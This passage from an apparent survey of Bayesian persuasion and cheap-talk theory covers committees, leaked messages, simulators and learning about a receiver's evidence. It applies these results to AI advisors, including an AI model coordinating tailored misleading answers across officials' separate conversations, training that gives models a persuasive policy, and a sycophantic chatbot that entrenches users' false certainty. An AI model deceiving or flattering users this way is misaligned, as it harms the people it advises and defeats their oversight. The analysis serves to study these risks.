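Whether the decision-maker's evidence hurts communication depends on how it changes her response to a lie. *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2012) assumes that her signal is either exactly right or pure noise, and that she can't tell which. If the advisor's message contradicts the signal, she concludes that the signal was noise and follows the message. Unlike in Moreno de Barreda's model, her signal doesn't correct his exaggerations. If he tells the truth, her signal tends to agree with him and brings her choice closer to the right one. Any set of ranges he could credibly use without her signal remains credible with it, and more informative ones become possible. At a bias of 0.25, he can tell her something, whereas an uninformed decision-maker would learn nothing from him.

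Evidence about a different matter can also help. In Chiba and Hori's example, the regulator's effective bias is 1/6 if the depositor doesn't know her own savings and 1/8 if she does. Her knowledge moves the dividing point between the regulator's two reports from 1/6 to 1/4, which makes the reports more useful.

Miyahara and Sadakane show that the choice of what to investigate matters too. A doctoral student must choose between empirical work, theoretical work on the same subject, and game theory. Her supervisor knows which is most promising but wants her to choose something one step more theoretical. If she does no research, his advice never changes her choice. If she investigates the middle option, he may honestly tell her when empirical work is best, because denying it might lead her to choose game theory, which is more theoretical than he wants. When the three fields are about equally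 promising and her research takes little effort but is barely informative, her expected loss falls from about 2/3 to 1/3. If she must divide her effort equally among the three fields, this fails once the supervisor's bias exceeds 0.7.

### What commitment would change

A regulator that could commit would tell the depositor the exact share to leave in the bank. Under any policy she knows, her choices are right on average, so the regulator's average loss is hers plus *b*². Before it learns the state, the regulator therefore wants her to be as accurate as possible. It can't give her exact reports under cheap talk because, once it knows the right share, it would rather exaggerate. Commitment would cut her loss to zero, so she would have no use for her signal. But the stay-or-run depositor can gain from the regulator's commitment only if her signal is hidden.

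### Which model fits an AI advisor

Commitment requires a policy fixed in advance and a decision-maker who knows that policy. AI models may meet the first condition better than people do, because training largely settles how a model will respond before anyone uses it. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) uses this point to argue that the Bayesian persuasion framework applies to AI models. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and ratings tend to rise when people believe the model has followed their instructions. The paper concludes that this training gives the model a policy designed to persuade.

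The argument doesn't establish the second condition. Suppose a developer trains its model to be slightly more reassuring. If users can see the change, they trust the model less, and the developer has to take that into account, as an advisor with commitment does. If they can't, their trust stays the same, and the developer gains by making the model more reassuring still. This can continue until users learn from experience how little the reassurances mean. Their trust then matches the policy, and the developer can't gain by changing it again, as in cheap talk. A policy that training has fixed but users can't observe should therefore eventually produce the same results as cheap talk, possibly after a period in which users trust the model too much.

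*Truthful AI Advisors* uses Crawford and Sobel's ranges as a benchmark for testing language models' reports. A strategic advisor could credibly distinguish at most seven ranges at a bias of 0.01, four at 0.04 and two at 0.12.

A model could also describe its policy to the user. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) has a language model explain during the conversation how its message depends on the facts, instead of assuming the other side already knows. That makes the policy easier to understand, but the explanation is cheap talk unless the user or someone she trusts can check it. Outside testers could check it by giving the model many cases with known answers and publishing how often it wrongly reassures people. This works only if the developer doesn't change the model afterwards and the model treats testers the same way it treats users.

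Repeated use gives an advisor another reason to be honest, since the user can stop listening after a lie. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, show that a decision-maker who faces a series of new problems can in principle use this threat to get her best possible payoff. But if the two sides can renegotiate, they can't sustain any outcome close to that payoff. They can still sustain a compromise in which the expert may tell the truth and the decision-maker doesn't use it entirely to her own advantage.

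## Theory: separate messages to several decision-makers

So far the advisor has had one person to persuade, but many decisions are made by a committee, cabinet or board whose members may all consult the same advisor. The advisor can make one statement that everyone sees (a shared message) or write to each member separately (individual messages). Writing separately lets it tell members different things about the same question.

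### Three votes, two needed

Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, consider a government that wants a committee of three to ban cars on certain days of the year. The ban needs two votes. All three members want the ban only if it benefits society, and they put the chance of that at 30%. Each votes for the ban if she thinks it at least as likely to help as to harm. The numbers are the same as in the prosecutor example, so the best shared message gets the ban passed 60% of the time. In 100 cases, the government recommends all 30 beneficial bans and 30 of the 70 harmful ones.

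Individual messages raise this to 75%. Each of the three members will follow up to 30 false recommendations in 100 cases, for a total of 90. A shared message gives all three members a false recommendation for each harmful ban, although two votes are enough to pass it. With individual messages, the government instead sends a false recommendation to two members, chosen at random for each harmful ban, and tells the third the truth. It can then pass 45 harmful bans with 90 false recommendations, instead of 30.

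For this to work, the government has to coordinate the messages. If it decides independently at random whether to send each member a false recommendation, sometimes only one member receives one, which achieves nothing, and sometimes all three do, when two are enough.

| Government's messages | Ban passes | Each member's vote is right | Committee's decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% | 70% |
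| Shared | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Individual, independent | 58% | 70% | 72% |
| Individual, coordinated | 75% | 70% | 55% |

A single decision-maker who knows the message policy can't do worse on average than she would without an advisor. The last row shows that a committee can do worse, even though each member votes correctly as often as before. The government's messages cause two members to make mistakes at the same time, and two wrong votes decide the outcome.

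The gain from individual messages depends on the voting rule. If the ban needed all three votes, the government would have no votes to spare, so individual messages would gain it nothing. In a committee of 101 where 51 votes are enough, the ban would pass 89% of the time with individual messages.

### Members who ask when their vote matters

A careful member might see through this. Her vote is decisive only when the other two disagree. Under the coordinated policy, they never disagree about a beneficial ban, because the government recommends it to all three. So if she is advised to vote for the ban and her vote is decisive, the ban must be harmful, and she should vote against it. Economists call this the swing voter's curse.

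Kerman and colleagues looked for the government's best policy whose messages members would still follow when they reason this way. Unless the vote must be unanimous, no single vote is ever decisive under that policy. This reasoning protects small committees much better than large ones. With three members, the government has to tell all of them the same thing, and the chance that the ban passes falls back to 60%. In the committee of 101, the government only has to mislead 52 members at a time instead of 51, and the ban still passes 88% of the time.

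It can also backfire, because if every member expects the others to vote for the ban, no single vote can change the result and they may all vote for it whatever they have heard. In a later version of the paper, *Persuading sincere and strategic voters*, Kerman and colleagues identify this as the government's best equilibrium, but they find it unappealing and focus on members who vote according to their beliefs. Chan, Li and Wang (2015) studied members who differ in how easily they are convinced. The best individual messages then produce different winning majorities on different occasions, and a member can't tell from her own message which majority she has joined.

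### Members with evidence of their own

Suppose a board of three votes on a project that is equally likely to succeed or fail. Each member wants to approve successes and reject failures, and each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Without advice, they vote according to their signals and the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

Now suppose an advisor sees all three signals and wants every project approved. If the project will succeed, the advisor recommends approval to everyone. If the project will fail, members with good signals still vote for the project. A member with a bad signal follows a recommendation to approve as long as she receives one in at most three sevenths of the cases where the project will fail and her signal is bad. The advisor sends these false recommendations only to complete a majority, so it sends one when a single member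 has a good signal and two when nobody does.

If members vote according to their beliefs, the board now approves about 89% of failing projects. Each member's vote is still right 70% of the time, so her evidence keeps its full stand-alone value, but the board's decision is right only 56% of the time, down from 78.4%. The members could get back to at least 78.4% by pooling their signals and messages before voting, because they would then be equivalent to a single decision-maker with three signals.

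If board members don't pool their evidence, they can know a great deal collectively and still have little protection against an advisor. In their survey, Bergemann and Morris extend Blackwell's ranking of evidence to groups and find that better evidence constrains an omniscient advisor only if it improves what members know individually. For example, suppose one member knows that project Red will fail and project Blue will succeed, and another knows which of the two is before the board. Together they know whether the project will succeed, but neither has any evidence about that alone, so the advisor has as much freedom as if they knew nothing.

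### Whether the advisor wants actions to coincide

In *Private Bayesian persuasion*, Arieli and Babichenko (2019) worked out the best individual messages for people who each make their own decision. Suppose three depositors without signals would gain 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 from staying in a solvent bank. Since the bank is as likely to be solvent as not, these numbers are also the largest shares of insolvent cases in which the regulator can falsely reassure them. The regulator's best shared message has to persuade the most cautious depositor, so it can reassure them in only 10% of insolvent cases. Over 100 banks, depositors stay 165 times out of a possible 300. With individual messages, the regulator can reassure each depositor as often as her own limit allows, and they stay 225 times.

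The regulator may also care whether depositors stay at the same banks. If a bank survives only when nearly everyone stays, each additional depositor who stays may be worth more to the regulator than the last. Arieli and Babichenko show that with such an aim, which economists call supermodular, the regulator should make its reassurances coincide as much as possible. To do this, it can draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each insolvent bank and reassure every depositor whose limit is higher. All three depositors then stay in 10% of insolvent banks, the first two in another 40%, and only the first in a further 40%.

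If each additional depositor is worth less to the regulator than the last, its objective is submodular and it spreads its reassurances out. It can keep at least one depositor in every insolvent bank by reassuring the second whenever it warns the first. *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2016) shows that an advisor can compute its best policy efficiently, even for a large group, if it cares only about how many people it persuades. The problem can be much harder if the advisor also cares which people it persuades.

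Bergemann and Morris give the general rule that an advisor should use shared messages if it wants people's actions to move together, and individual ones if it wants them to move apart. An advisor may want actions to move apart as a goal in itself. Suppose a government needs at least one of two firms to invest. Good and bad markets are equally likely, and each firm gains 0.6 by investing in a good market and loses 1 by investing in a bad one. The government can recommend investment to both firms in a good market and to one, chosen at random, in a bad market. At least one firm then always invests, compared with 80% of the time under the best shared message.

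An advisor may also want people to act together because that makes them easier to persuade. Suppose the gain in a good market is only 0.4, but each firm earns 0.05 more if the other invests too. A shared message can get both firms to invest in 47% of bad markets, compared with 45% for each firm if the government never misled both at once. If the firms are competitors, and each earns 0.05 less when the other invests, separate messages can mislead each firm in 35% of bad markets, compared with 33% for a shared message.

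The rule also explains the committee, since a third vote adds nothing under majority rule but is essential under unanimity. The rule needs qualifying when people differ, because even a regulator that wants all three depositors to act together does better with individual messages. A shared message has to convince the most cautious depositor.

### Comparing notes

Individual messages lose their advantage for the government if committee members show them to each other. Whenever a harmful car ban passes under the coordinated policy, one member has heard the truth. If she tells the others, they reject the ban. A government that expects this will go back to a shared message. The committee will then be right 70% of the time instead of 55%, but its members will be no better off than they would be with no advice.

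In *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024) calculated how much an advisor loses when only some messages leak. In their example, a seller has three buyers, who will tolerate false recommendations for 100%, 50% and 0.1% of bad products. Arieli and Babichenko's policy earns the seller about 0.9 on each bad product. But the third buyer receives a warning about almost every bad product and never about a good one. If she shares a warning, the others learn that the product is bad, and the seller's earnings on bad products fall to about 0.002. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that one leaked message can defeat this policy whenever people's limits on false recommendations differ.

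The seller can protect itself by sometimes warning buyers about good products too, which Haghtalab and colleagues call subsampling. If it recommends a good product to each buyer only half the time, a leaked warning no longer proves that the product is bad. The seller must also cut its false recommendations to a quarter of their former level, which leaves it earning about 0.22 on each bad product. It loses half its sales of good products, so in the example it would earn more by telling everyone the truth unless at least about 84% of its products were bad.

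Masking costs less when leaks are random. The seller warns the third buyer about every product, good or bad, so sharing her message reveals nothing about the product. If one randomly chosen buyer broadcasts her message, masking raises the seller's guaranteed earnings on bad products from about a third of the original amount to about two thirds.

For larger groups, the loss from leaked messages depends on the advisor's aim. If it needs people to act together and each of them might see any *k* of the others' messages, its payoff can fall by a factor of roughly 2 to the power *k*. In the worst examples with 1,000 people, once around ten messages leak to each person, the advisor gains no more from individual messages than from a shared one. If each additional person adds less to the payoff than the last, the payoff falls only by a factor of about *k*. Random leaks can do much less harm: if *k*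 random people confide in one other person, the advisor can keep a fixed fraction of its payoff however large *k* is.

The most sceptical member is often the most useful one to ask, because the advisor has had to tell her the truth most often. But if the advisor expects her to pass on its messages, it may tell her nothing useful.

### Different true facts for different voters

An advisor can tailor its messages to different groups without lying or committing to a messaging policy. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) studies a challenger whose position is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 (left) to 1 (right), with the status quo at 0. Left voters' ideal position is −0.2 and right voters' is 0.4, and the challenger needs the support of both groups. He can be vague about his position, but he can't lie. He has no chance with a public campaign, because any information that leads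 left voters to prefer him leads right voters to reject him.

With private advertisements, the candidate tells left voters whether his position is between −0.4 and 0.2, and right voters whether it is between −0.4 and 0.8. Each range is just attractive enough, on average, to win over the voters who are told his position is in it. He wins whenever his position is in both ranges, which happens 30% of the time. If the right voters' ideal moves further away, to 0.5, his chances rise to about 34%, because voters who are less satisfied with the status quo will accept a wider range.

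If right voters see the advertisement meant for the left, they learn that the candidate's position is between −0.4 and 0.2, which on average is to the left of the status quo, and they reject him. Titova concludes that publishing every advertisement would make targeting no more effective than a public campaign. However, the advertisements have to be published before the vote. In 2018, two years after the Brexit referendum, Facebook released 1,433 targeted advertisements from the Vote Leave campaign.

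The challenger's advantage also disappears if voters can't verify what he tells them, or if his rival can target voters equally well, since the two then reveal everything. He also can't persuade a left and a right voter who are jointly decisive and care only about the result. Each knows that her vote matters only if the other also supports him, so they evaluate him on the same information. If they care even slightly about which side they personally vote for, he can still win.

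Publishing messages can leave people with different interests worse off, even when the messages are true. Suppose one of three committee members would lose 3 from a proposal and the others would each gain 1, but nobody knows who would lose. Each member would lose 1/3 on average, so they all vote against it. If an advisor publicly names the loser, the other two vote in favour. The proposal then passes every time, so before hearing the name, all three members would have preferred to learn nothing.

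### One AI model advising many officials

Officials who consult the same AI model in separate conversations receive individual messages by default. To use the coordinated policy against them, the model would need an aim that extended across conversations, which the theory assumes. It would also have to coordinate its answers, because uncoordinated messages gained the government nothing. It could do this without shared memory or communication between conversations if its answers depended on who was asking and on something visible in every conversation, such as the wording of the proposal.

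The officials could guard against this by showing each other the model's answers before they vote, or their agency could keep a record that all of them can read. Either safeguard works only when the answers differ. If the model overlooks the same risk in every conversation, its answers will agree, and the officials may trust them more. Comparing answers would also fail to reveal deliberate deception through a shared message, which misleads all three members in 30 cases out of 100 in the car-ban example.

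To find such an error, officials need evidence that doesn't come from the model, preferably from several sources. Without advice, the board of three was right 78.4% of the time only because its members' signals were independent. If all three had relied on the same source, the board would have been right 70% of the time, the same as one member alone.

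## Theory: learning the evidence by simulation and repeated contact

A regulator that knows nothing about a depositor's evidence can plan for the worst, but it may also be able to learn more by testing its messages on a simulation of her or watching what she does over many decisions. Asking her gained it nothing when she could only stay or run, because it had to give her a reason to answer honestly. With simulation and observation it doesn't have to, as long as she doesn't change her behaviour to influence what it learns.

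### Questions to a simulator

Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, studied an advisor that can ask a simulator a limited number of questions before it fixes its message policy. In each question, the advisor specifies a policy and one message from it, and the simulator returns what the decision-maker would do after receiving that message. The decision-maker later sees the policy the advisor chose. She doesn't need to know about the questions, because the answers depend only on her type and so she would learn nothing new about the state from them.

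In the model, the decision-maker chooses between two actions, and any message that persuades one type also persuades every more optimistic type. Each answer therefore shows whether her optimism is above or below a cutoff, which the advisor sets by choosing the question.

The depositor who would gain only 0.5 from staying with a solvent bank stays if she thinks the probability of solvency is at least two thirds. Suppose her friend's remarks leave her belief at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, each a quarter of the time. On her own she stays only at 0.8, which earns her 0.05 on average.

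Without a simulator, the regulator's best policy is one that persuades all four types, which limits it to falsely reassuring her in 12.5% of insolvent cases. If it can ask the simulator one question, it should ask whether she would stay if it said "stay" about every solvent bank and half of the insolvent ones. She would stay only if her belief is 0.6 or 0.8. If the answer is yes, the regulator can falsely reassure her in 75% of insolvent cases, and if it is no, the regulator keeps to 12.5%.

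A second question identifies her type exactly. If she answered yes to the first, the regulator asks whether she would stay with no message, which she would do only at 0.8. If she answered no, it asks whether she would stay if it falsely reassured her in a quarter of insolvent cases, which she would do at 0.4 but not at 0.2. The regulator can then use the policy of an advisor that sees her signal.

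| Questions to the simulator | How often she stays | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 0.188 |
| One | 65.6% | 0.094 |
| Two | 70% | 0.05 |

One question halves her payoff, and two reduce it to the stand-alone value of her signal. The number of questions it takes to lower her payoff depends on her belief. With a belief of 0.6, she earns 0.25 if the regulator has no simulator, but nothing after one question. With a belief of 0.4, she earns 0.125 until the second question.

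The regulator has to plan its questions together. If it used the first to single out the type with a belief of 0.2, the second couldn't tell all three remaining types apart, and the depositor would stay at most 68.8% of the time. Harris and colleagues point out that the best first question may therefore bring little immediate benefit.

They solve the planning problem by working backwards from the groups the advisor could end up with. With *K* questions, the advisor can sort the types into up to 2^*K* groups, or 1,024 groups with ten questions. The advisor first computes the best set of cutoffs, starting with small ranges of types and building up to larger ones. It then asks about the middle cutoff, and after each answer it asks about the middle one of those that remain.

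If there are very many types or states, the advisor can sort them into 1/ε roughly equally likely bands. Its payoff then falls short of the best possible by at most a fixed multiple of ε. The computing time grows as a power of 1/ε, however many questions the advisor may ask.

An imperfect simulator still helps. Suppose that, with probability 1 − γ, the simulated person's rank among the types is within a fraction δ of the population of the real person's rank. The advisor can then get about a share 1 − γ of what a perfect simulator would allow, minus an amount proportional to δ, by treating her as slightly more sceptical than the simulation suggests. It errs in this direction because overestimating her belief does more harm than underestimating it. If the regulator mistakes a belief of 0.4 for 0.6, it reassures her too often and she always runs. If it mistakes 0.6 for 0.4, she still stays 73%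 of the time, compared with 90% if it had been right.

### When the questions become hard to choose

The method depends on types that can be ordered along a line, but some sources of information don't follow that order. A survey might reveal which newspaper someone reads without showing whether she is more or less optimistic than other people. Harris and colleagues prove that choosing the best questions is then NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. A third action also makes the problem harder, because one question may then separate many types at once and the types no longer form a single line. These results concern finding the best questions in the hardest cases, so they offer a decision-maker little protection from an advisor that only needs fairly good ones.

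The depositor may be better protected by the information needed to build the simulator. In the model, it responds as she would after seeing her actual private signal, so its builder must already have had that signal or something that reveals it. Harris and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could experiment on a few of its users, or that a start-up could try its pitch on smaller investors first. Such tests show how similar people respond, but not what a friend told this depositor. A simulator that contains the friend's remark is just as useful to the regulator if the remark was false, since the results also hold for someone who acts on false news that she believes.

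A simulator can more easily reproduce how someone reasons. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave language models equations for updating beliefs and had them judge cases from the records of London's Old Bailey court. Large models could follow Bayes's rule and several biased rules from instructions alone, while small ones needed training. Cheng and colleagues then trained small models to persuade simulated judges. Models trained on judges with different biases changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on Bayesian judges.

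### Learning from past decisions

An advisor without a simulator can learn from what people did after earlier messages. Researchers measure its progress by its total regret, which is the gap between its total reward over *T* rounds and the best policy's. If total regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average gap per round approaches zero.

Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2020) were the first to study such learning in Bayesian persuasion, in *Online Bayesian Persuasion*. In their model, an adversary picks the decision-maker's type in each round from a list the advisor knows. Over many rounds, the advisor's average payoff approaches that of the best single policy for that sequence of types. In *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion*, Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2023) considered an advisor that sees only the decision-maker's actions. They reduced the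 growth of its regret, the total shortfall from the best single policy over *T* rounds, from *T* to the power 4/5 to roughly the square root of *T*, the slowest growth possible.

The advisor in these models must know the payoffs of every possible type and the prior probability of each state. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) drops both requirements. Computing the policy is also hard. Castiglioni and colleagues showed that an advisor with limited computing time per round can't in general guarantee even a fixed share of the best policy's payoff. Bernasconi and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the decision-maker choose from a menu of policies, which in effect makes her report her type.

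In the version without a menu, the advisor learns which policy works well across all types but never learns which type it is facing today, so a decision-maker can still gain from hiding her type.

### Finding a source by the jumps in behaviour

Vurankaya and Topcu consider an advisor that doesn't even have a list of types. The decision-maker's source of private signals stays the same from round to round, but the advisor doesn't know what the signals are or how accurate they are. It sees only the state and the decision-maker's actions.

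The example of the original depositor, who gains 0.9 from a solvent bank and has a signal that is right 70% of the time, shows how the advisor can work out a decision-maker's evidence. The regulator can control how strongly "stay" favours solvency by changing how often it says "stay" about insolvent banks. The table lists the belief each version of the message would produce in someone with no other evidence, and how the depositor responds.

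| Belief the message alone would produce | How often she stays if the bank is solvent | How often she stays if it is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.323 | 0% | 0% |
| Between 0.323 and 0.722 | 70% | 30% |
| Above 0.722 | 100% | 100% |

Her behaviour jumps at 0.323, where the message becomes strong enough to persuade her if her signal is good, and again at 0.722, where it becomes strong enough even if her signal is bad. The size of each jump shows how common the corresponding signal is. The first jump is 70 percentage points for solvent banks and 30 for insolvent ones. From this the regulator can work out how accurate her friend's remarks are without hearing them: they give her a good signal for 70% of solvent banks and 30% of insolvent ones.

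With more states, her signals can divide the possible beliefs into very many regions. Vurankaya and Topcu show that the advisor can avoid exploring each one by drawing a random line through the set of beliefs, from a point where she would almost always choose one action to a point where she would almost always choose the other. All the jumps along this line go in the same direction, and there is at most one per signal, so the advisor can find each one by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. It then chooses a policy that keeps a small distance from the estimated jumps, because a message that falls just short of a jump has no effect on a decision-maker with the corresponding signal.

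This advisor also learns about the source without learning today's signal. It ends up in the same position as the regulator that knew the depositor had a signal but couldn't see it. If the depositor's signal is right 70% of the time, both sides gain when the regulator learns about it, but if it is right 82.5% of the time, her payoff falls from 0.293 to 0.284.

### What regret of *T* to the power 3/4 means

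The regret in Vurankaya and Topcu's model grows roughly as *T* to the power 3/4 over *T* rounds because the advisor has to explore. Suppose the advisor wants its errors to be no larger than *e*. It needs about 1/*e*² observations to estimate how often the decision-maker takes an action with that precision. To detect signals that nearly reveal the state, the advisor also has to test messages that almost rule out one of the states, and it then waits about 1/*e* rounds for each useful observation in that state. Exploration therefore takes about 1/*e*³ rounds, and every later round adds about *e* to the regret. Total regret is lowest when *e* is about *T* to the power −1/4, and exploration and the later rounds then each contribute about *T* to the power 3/4.

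If we ignore constants, an advisor with 10,000 rounds would explore for 1,000 of them and fall short by about 10% on average. It would need 160,000 rounds to halve that shortfall. The constants grow with the number of states and signals, though not exponentially. Computing the final policy can take exponential time, and Vurankaya and Topcu don't know whether a better method could reduce the regret.

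The result depends on several assumptions:

- The source never changes, and the advisor knows how many different signals it can produce.
- The advisor knows the prior and the decision-maker's payoffs, and she has only two actions.
- Given the state, her signal is independent of the advisor's message.
- She knows the message policy, applies Bayes's rule correctly and does what is best for her in the current round.

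The advisor also has to see the state, which helps because it is correlated with the private signal. Vurankaya and Topcu note that in a related class of games, a player that sees only the other side's actions generally cannot do this kind of learning.

### Learning how she weighs evidence

The decision-maker may not apply Bayes's rule correctly, and an advisor can learn that too. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, studied people who change their minds too little. If the prior is μ and Bayes's rule would give ν, the decision-maker acts on the belief

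(1 − α)μ + αν

where α is a fixed number that the advisor doesn't know. A Bayesian has an α of 1, and someone who ignores all messages has an α of 0.

Pan and colleagues describe an online marketplace that warns merchants about fraud. Suppose a quarter of orders are fraudulent, and a merchant checks an order if she thinks fraud is at least 60% likely. The marketplace wants her to check as many orders as possible. If she were Bayesian, then out of every 100 orders it could flag all 25 fraudulent ones and about 17 honest ones. If her α is 0.7, her belief moves only 70% of the way to the Bayesian one, so the same warning would raise it from 25% to 49.5%, and she would check nothing. To raise her belief to 60%, a warning must be strong enough to raise a Bayesian's to 75%, so the marketplace can flag only about eight honest orders.

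Pan and colleagues have the advisor start from a low estimate of α and raise it in small steps until a warning fails. The advisor then returns to the last estimate that worked and continues with much smaller steps, squaring the step size each time (1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on). This approach limits overestimates because the merchant does not respond at all when the marketplace overestimates α. Underestimating α adds much less regret, since she still responds and the marketplace only flags fewer honest orders than it could. If the marketplace instead repeatedly tested the middle of the range where α must lie, many tests would overestimate α, and its regret would grow as the logarithm of *T*.

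With this method, regret grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of *T*, and no method can do better in general. Over a million rounds, the marketplace would use at most six step sizes, with at most one failed warning for each. The method also works with more states and actions.

A merchant who underreacts to evidence doesn't risk the losses that a credulous one would. If a belief partway between her prior and the Bayesian belief is enough to make her check an order, the full Bayesian belief would favour checking even more strongly. Pan and colleagues show that messages therefore can't leave such a decision-maker worse off on average than no messages. The advisor's task is harder if it also doesn't know her prior. Regret then grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *T*, and nobody has shown that an advisor can achieve this rate in general.

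### Rare decisions and changing sources

Vurankaya and Topcu's method needs thousands of decisions, which someone who moves her savings once a year will never make. An advisor can combine data from many people instead, but only if they share a source of evidence, such as a review site that all of a shop's customers read. Combining data would not help with a remark that one depositor heard from a friend.

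A person's way of reasoning is easier to learn than her evidence, because it carries over from one decision to the next. Pan and colleagues extend their method to priors and payoffs that change every round, as long as α stays the same. An advisor that sees the same person make many unrelated decisions may therefore learn how she weighs evidence long before it learns what evidence she has.

What the advisor has learned can become outdated when the decision-maker's source changes. Vurankaya and Topcu's advisor explores once and then keeps its policy. Suppose the regulator has learned that the depositor's signal is right 70% of the time, and the friend who supplies it then gets a better job at the bank and becomes right 82.5% of the time. The regulator's reassurances are no longer strong enough to persuade the depositor after bad news. She stays 44.6% of the time instead of 69.3%, and earns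 about 0.34. She would earn only 0.284 if the regulator knew about the friend's new job. Castiglioni's and Bernasconi's models allow the depositor's type to change every round, but they compare the advisor with the best fixed policy, so it can meet that standard without tracking those changes.

### A decision-maker who misleads the learner

A decision-maker who expects to deal with the advisor again may act against her short-term interest to influence what it learns. Suppose the reluctant depositor, who gains 0.5 from a solvent bank, faces a new bank each round and always starts with a belief of 0.4. The regulator is trying to find out whether her belief is 0.2 or 0.4, so it tests a policy that falsely reassures her in a quarter of insolvent cases. When she hears "stay", staying is worth 0.09 to her. If she stays, the regulator learns that her belief is 0.4 and raises its false reassurances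 to a third of insolvent cases, which leaves her with no expected gain in later rounds. If she runs, the regulator concludes that her belief is 0.2 and cuts its false reassurances to an eighth of insolvent cases. She then expects to gain 0.125 in every later round, which is more than the 0.09 she gave up by running.

*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) gives a method for handling such bluffs. In its main example, a company charges business users for each request to a language model and wants them to continue even when the company expects the model to fail. The company doesn't know how likely each user thinks the model is to succeed. It tests one policy at a time, records what the user does the first time a particular message appears, and then keeps the policy for a fixed number of rounds, ignoring her later choices. A bluff therefore hurts her immediately and benefits her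 only after a delay.

The delay works if the depositor values the future less than the present. If she values each round at 90% of the one before, the regulator has to wait 24 rounds to make her bluff unprofitable. At 99%, it has to wait 489 rounds. Li and Lin prove that with suitable delays, total regret grows only as the square of the logarithm of *T*.

If she values all rounds equally, no delay is long enough. Li and Lin show that for any learning method, some such decision-maker keeps the advisor's average shortfall at 1/16 or more of the most it could earn in a round, however long they interact. By behaving as if she had a different belief, she can in effect choose among all the policies the advisor might settle on. So the advisor has to give her a reason to reveal her true belief, just as it would if it asked her for it.

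Patience protects her only while the advisor is still unsure of her belief. Once it knows, it can threaten to tell her nothing more if she ever disobeys, and the threat works better the more she cares about the future. In one of Li and Lin's examples with two rounds, the advisor recommends its favourite action in the first, whatever the state, and gives her much better advice in the second. It earns 0.775 per round, compared with 0.7 from repeating the best one-round policy. She gets 0.2 in the first round and 0.8 in the second, an average of 0.5, which is what she would get per round with no advice.

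Li and Lin's decision-maker has one fixed belief and gets no new private evidence. In other models her signals or type change from round to round, or she underreacts to evidence, but these models all assume she does what seems best to her in the current round. It is therefore an open question how well an advisor could learn about a private source from a user who is willing to bluff. The same question applies to simulation, because a simulator built from someone's past behaviour will reproduce any bluffs in it. Harris and colleagues assume the simulator's accuracy.

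## When the decision-maker does not know the messages are tailored

So far the depositor has known how the regulator chooses its messages, which guarantees her at least the stand-alone value of her signal. If she is wrong about the policy, she may follow messages she should have ignored.

### Losing the minimum

Suppose her signal is right 70% of the time, which earns her 0.165 if she acts on it alone. She believes that the regulator can't see her signal and that it follows its best policy for that case, saying "stay" about every solvent bank and 38.6% of insolvent ones. In fact, it says "stay" about every bank.

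If her signal is good, hearing "stay" raises her belief in solvency from 0.7 to 0.86. If her signal is bad, it raises her belief from 0.3 to 0.526, which is just enough to make her stay. The message carries no information, so her belief should remain at 0.7 or 0.3. She stays every time and loses 0.05 on average, although she expected to earn 0.257. In 1,000 cases, she keeps her money in a failing bank 500 times, compared with 150 without an advisor.

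She could have ignored the regulator and earned 0.165, but she didn't because she used the wrong policy to calculate the value of its messages.

The opposite mistake, treating truthful messages as noise, can't take her below 0.165, because she would still earn that by acting on her own signal. She would miss the 0.45 she could have earned by following the regulator's messages. In the model of Pan and colleagues, the merchant who underreacts to fraud warnings also keeps her minimum payoff. She may or may not gain when the advisor learns of her bias, and Pan and colleagues give an example of each.

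Mistakes about the world can work the same way. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) studies advisors, such as corporate consultants, whose clients misjudge how two aspects of a problem are connected. A client who overestimates how often they and the consultant want the same action is easier to mislead and loses as a result, while a client who underestimates it gains at the consultant's expense.

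### Counting the same evidence twice

Tailored messages can mislead a decision-maker even when the advisor has no view of its own. Suppose the depositor's friend gives her good news about the bank, so she puts the probability of solvency at 0.7. She then asks a second person, whom she believes to have separate information that is also right 70% of the time. He has none, but he finds out what she has heard and agrees with it.

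She treats his answer as new evidence, and her belief rises to 0.845. If two more people give her the same answer, it reaches 0.967. The correct figure is still 0.7, because all four opinions come from one remark.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) applies this idea to a chatbot. A user has some initial evidence, which gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h*). She names one hypothesis, *h*\*, picking each *h* with probability *p*(*h*). An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example *d* drawn from the real world, and over many rounds she would approach the truth. The sycophantic chatbot instead draws its example from the world as it would be if *h*\* were true. She doesn't know this, so she applies Bayes's rule as if the example came from the real world.

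Averaged over the hypotheses she might name and the examples she might get, her new belief in *h* is

Σ*d* [*p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*) / Σ*h*′ *p*(*d*|*h*′) *p*(*h*′)] × [Σ*h*\* *p*(*d*|*h*\*) *p*(*h*\*)] = *p*(*h*)

The first bracket is Bayes's rule. The second is the probability that the chatbot produces example *d*, which cancels the denominator of the first. The remaining terms sum to *p*(*h*), the belief she started with. On average, her belief does not change in this round or any later one.

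Each user nevertheless becomes more certain. Someone who starts at 50% on whether a bank is solvent and gets examples of this kind in every round will end up almost sure of one answer. She is as likely to settle on the wrong answer as the right one, because the truth never affects what she sees. Her only error is about where the examples come from, and the result doesn't depend on her wanting to be right or habitually discounting unwelcome evidence.

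### The number game

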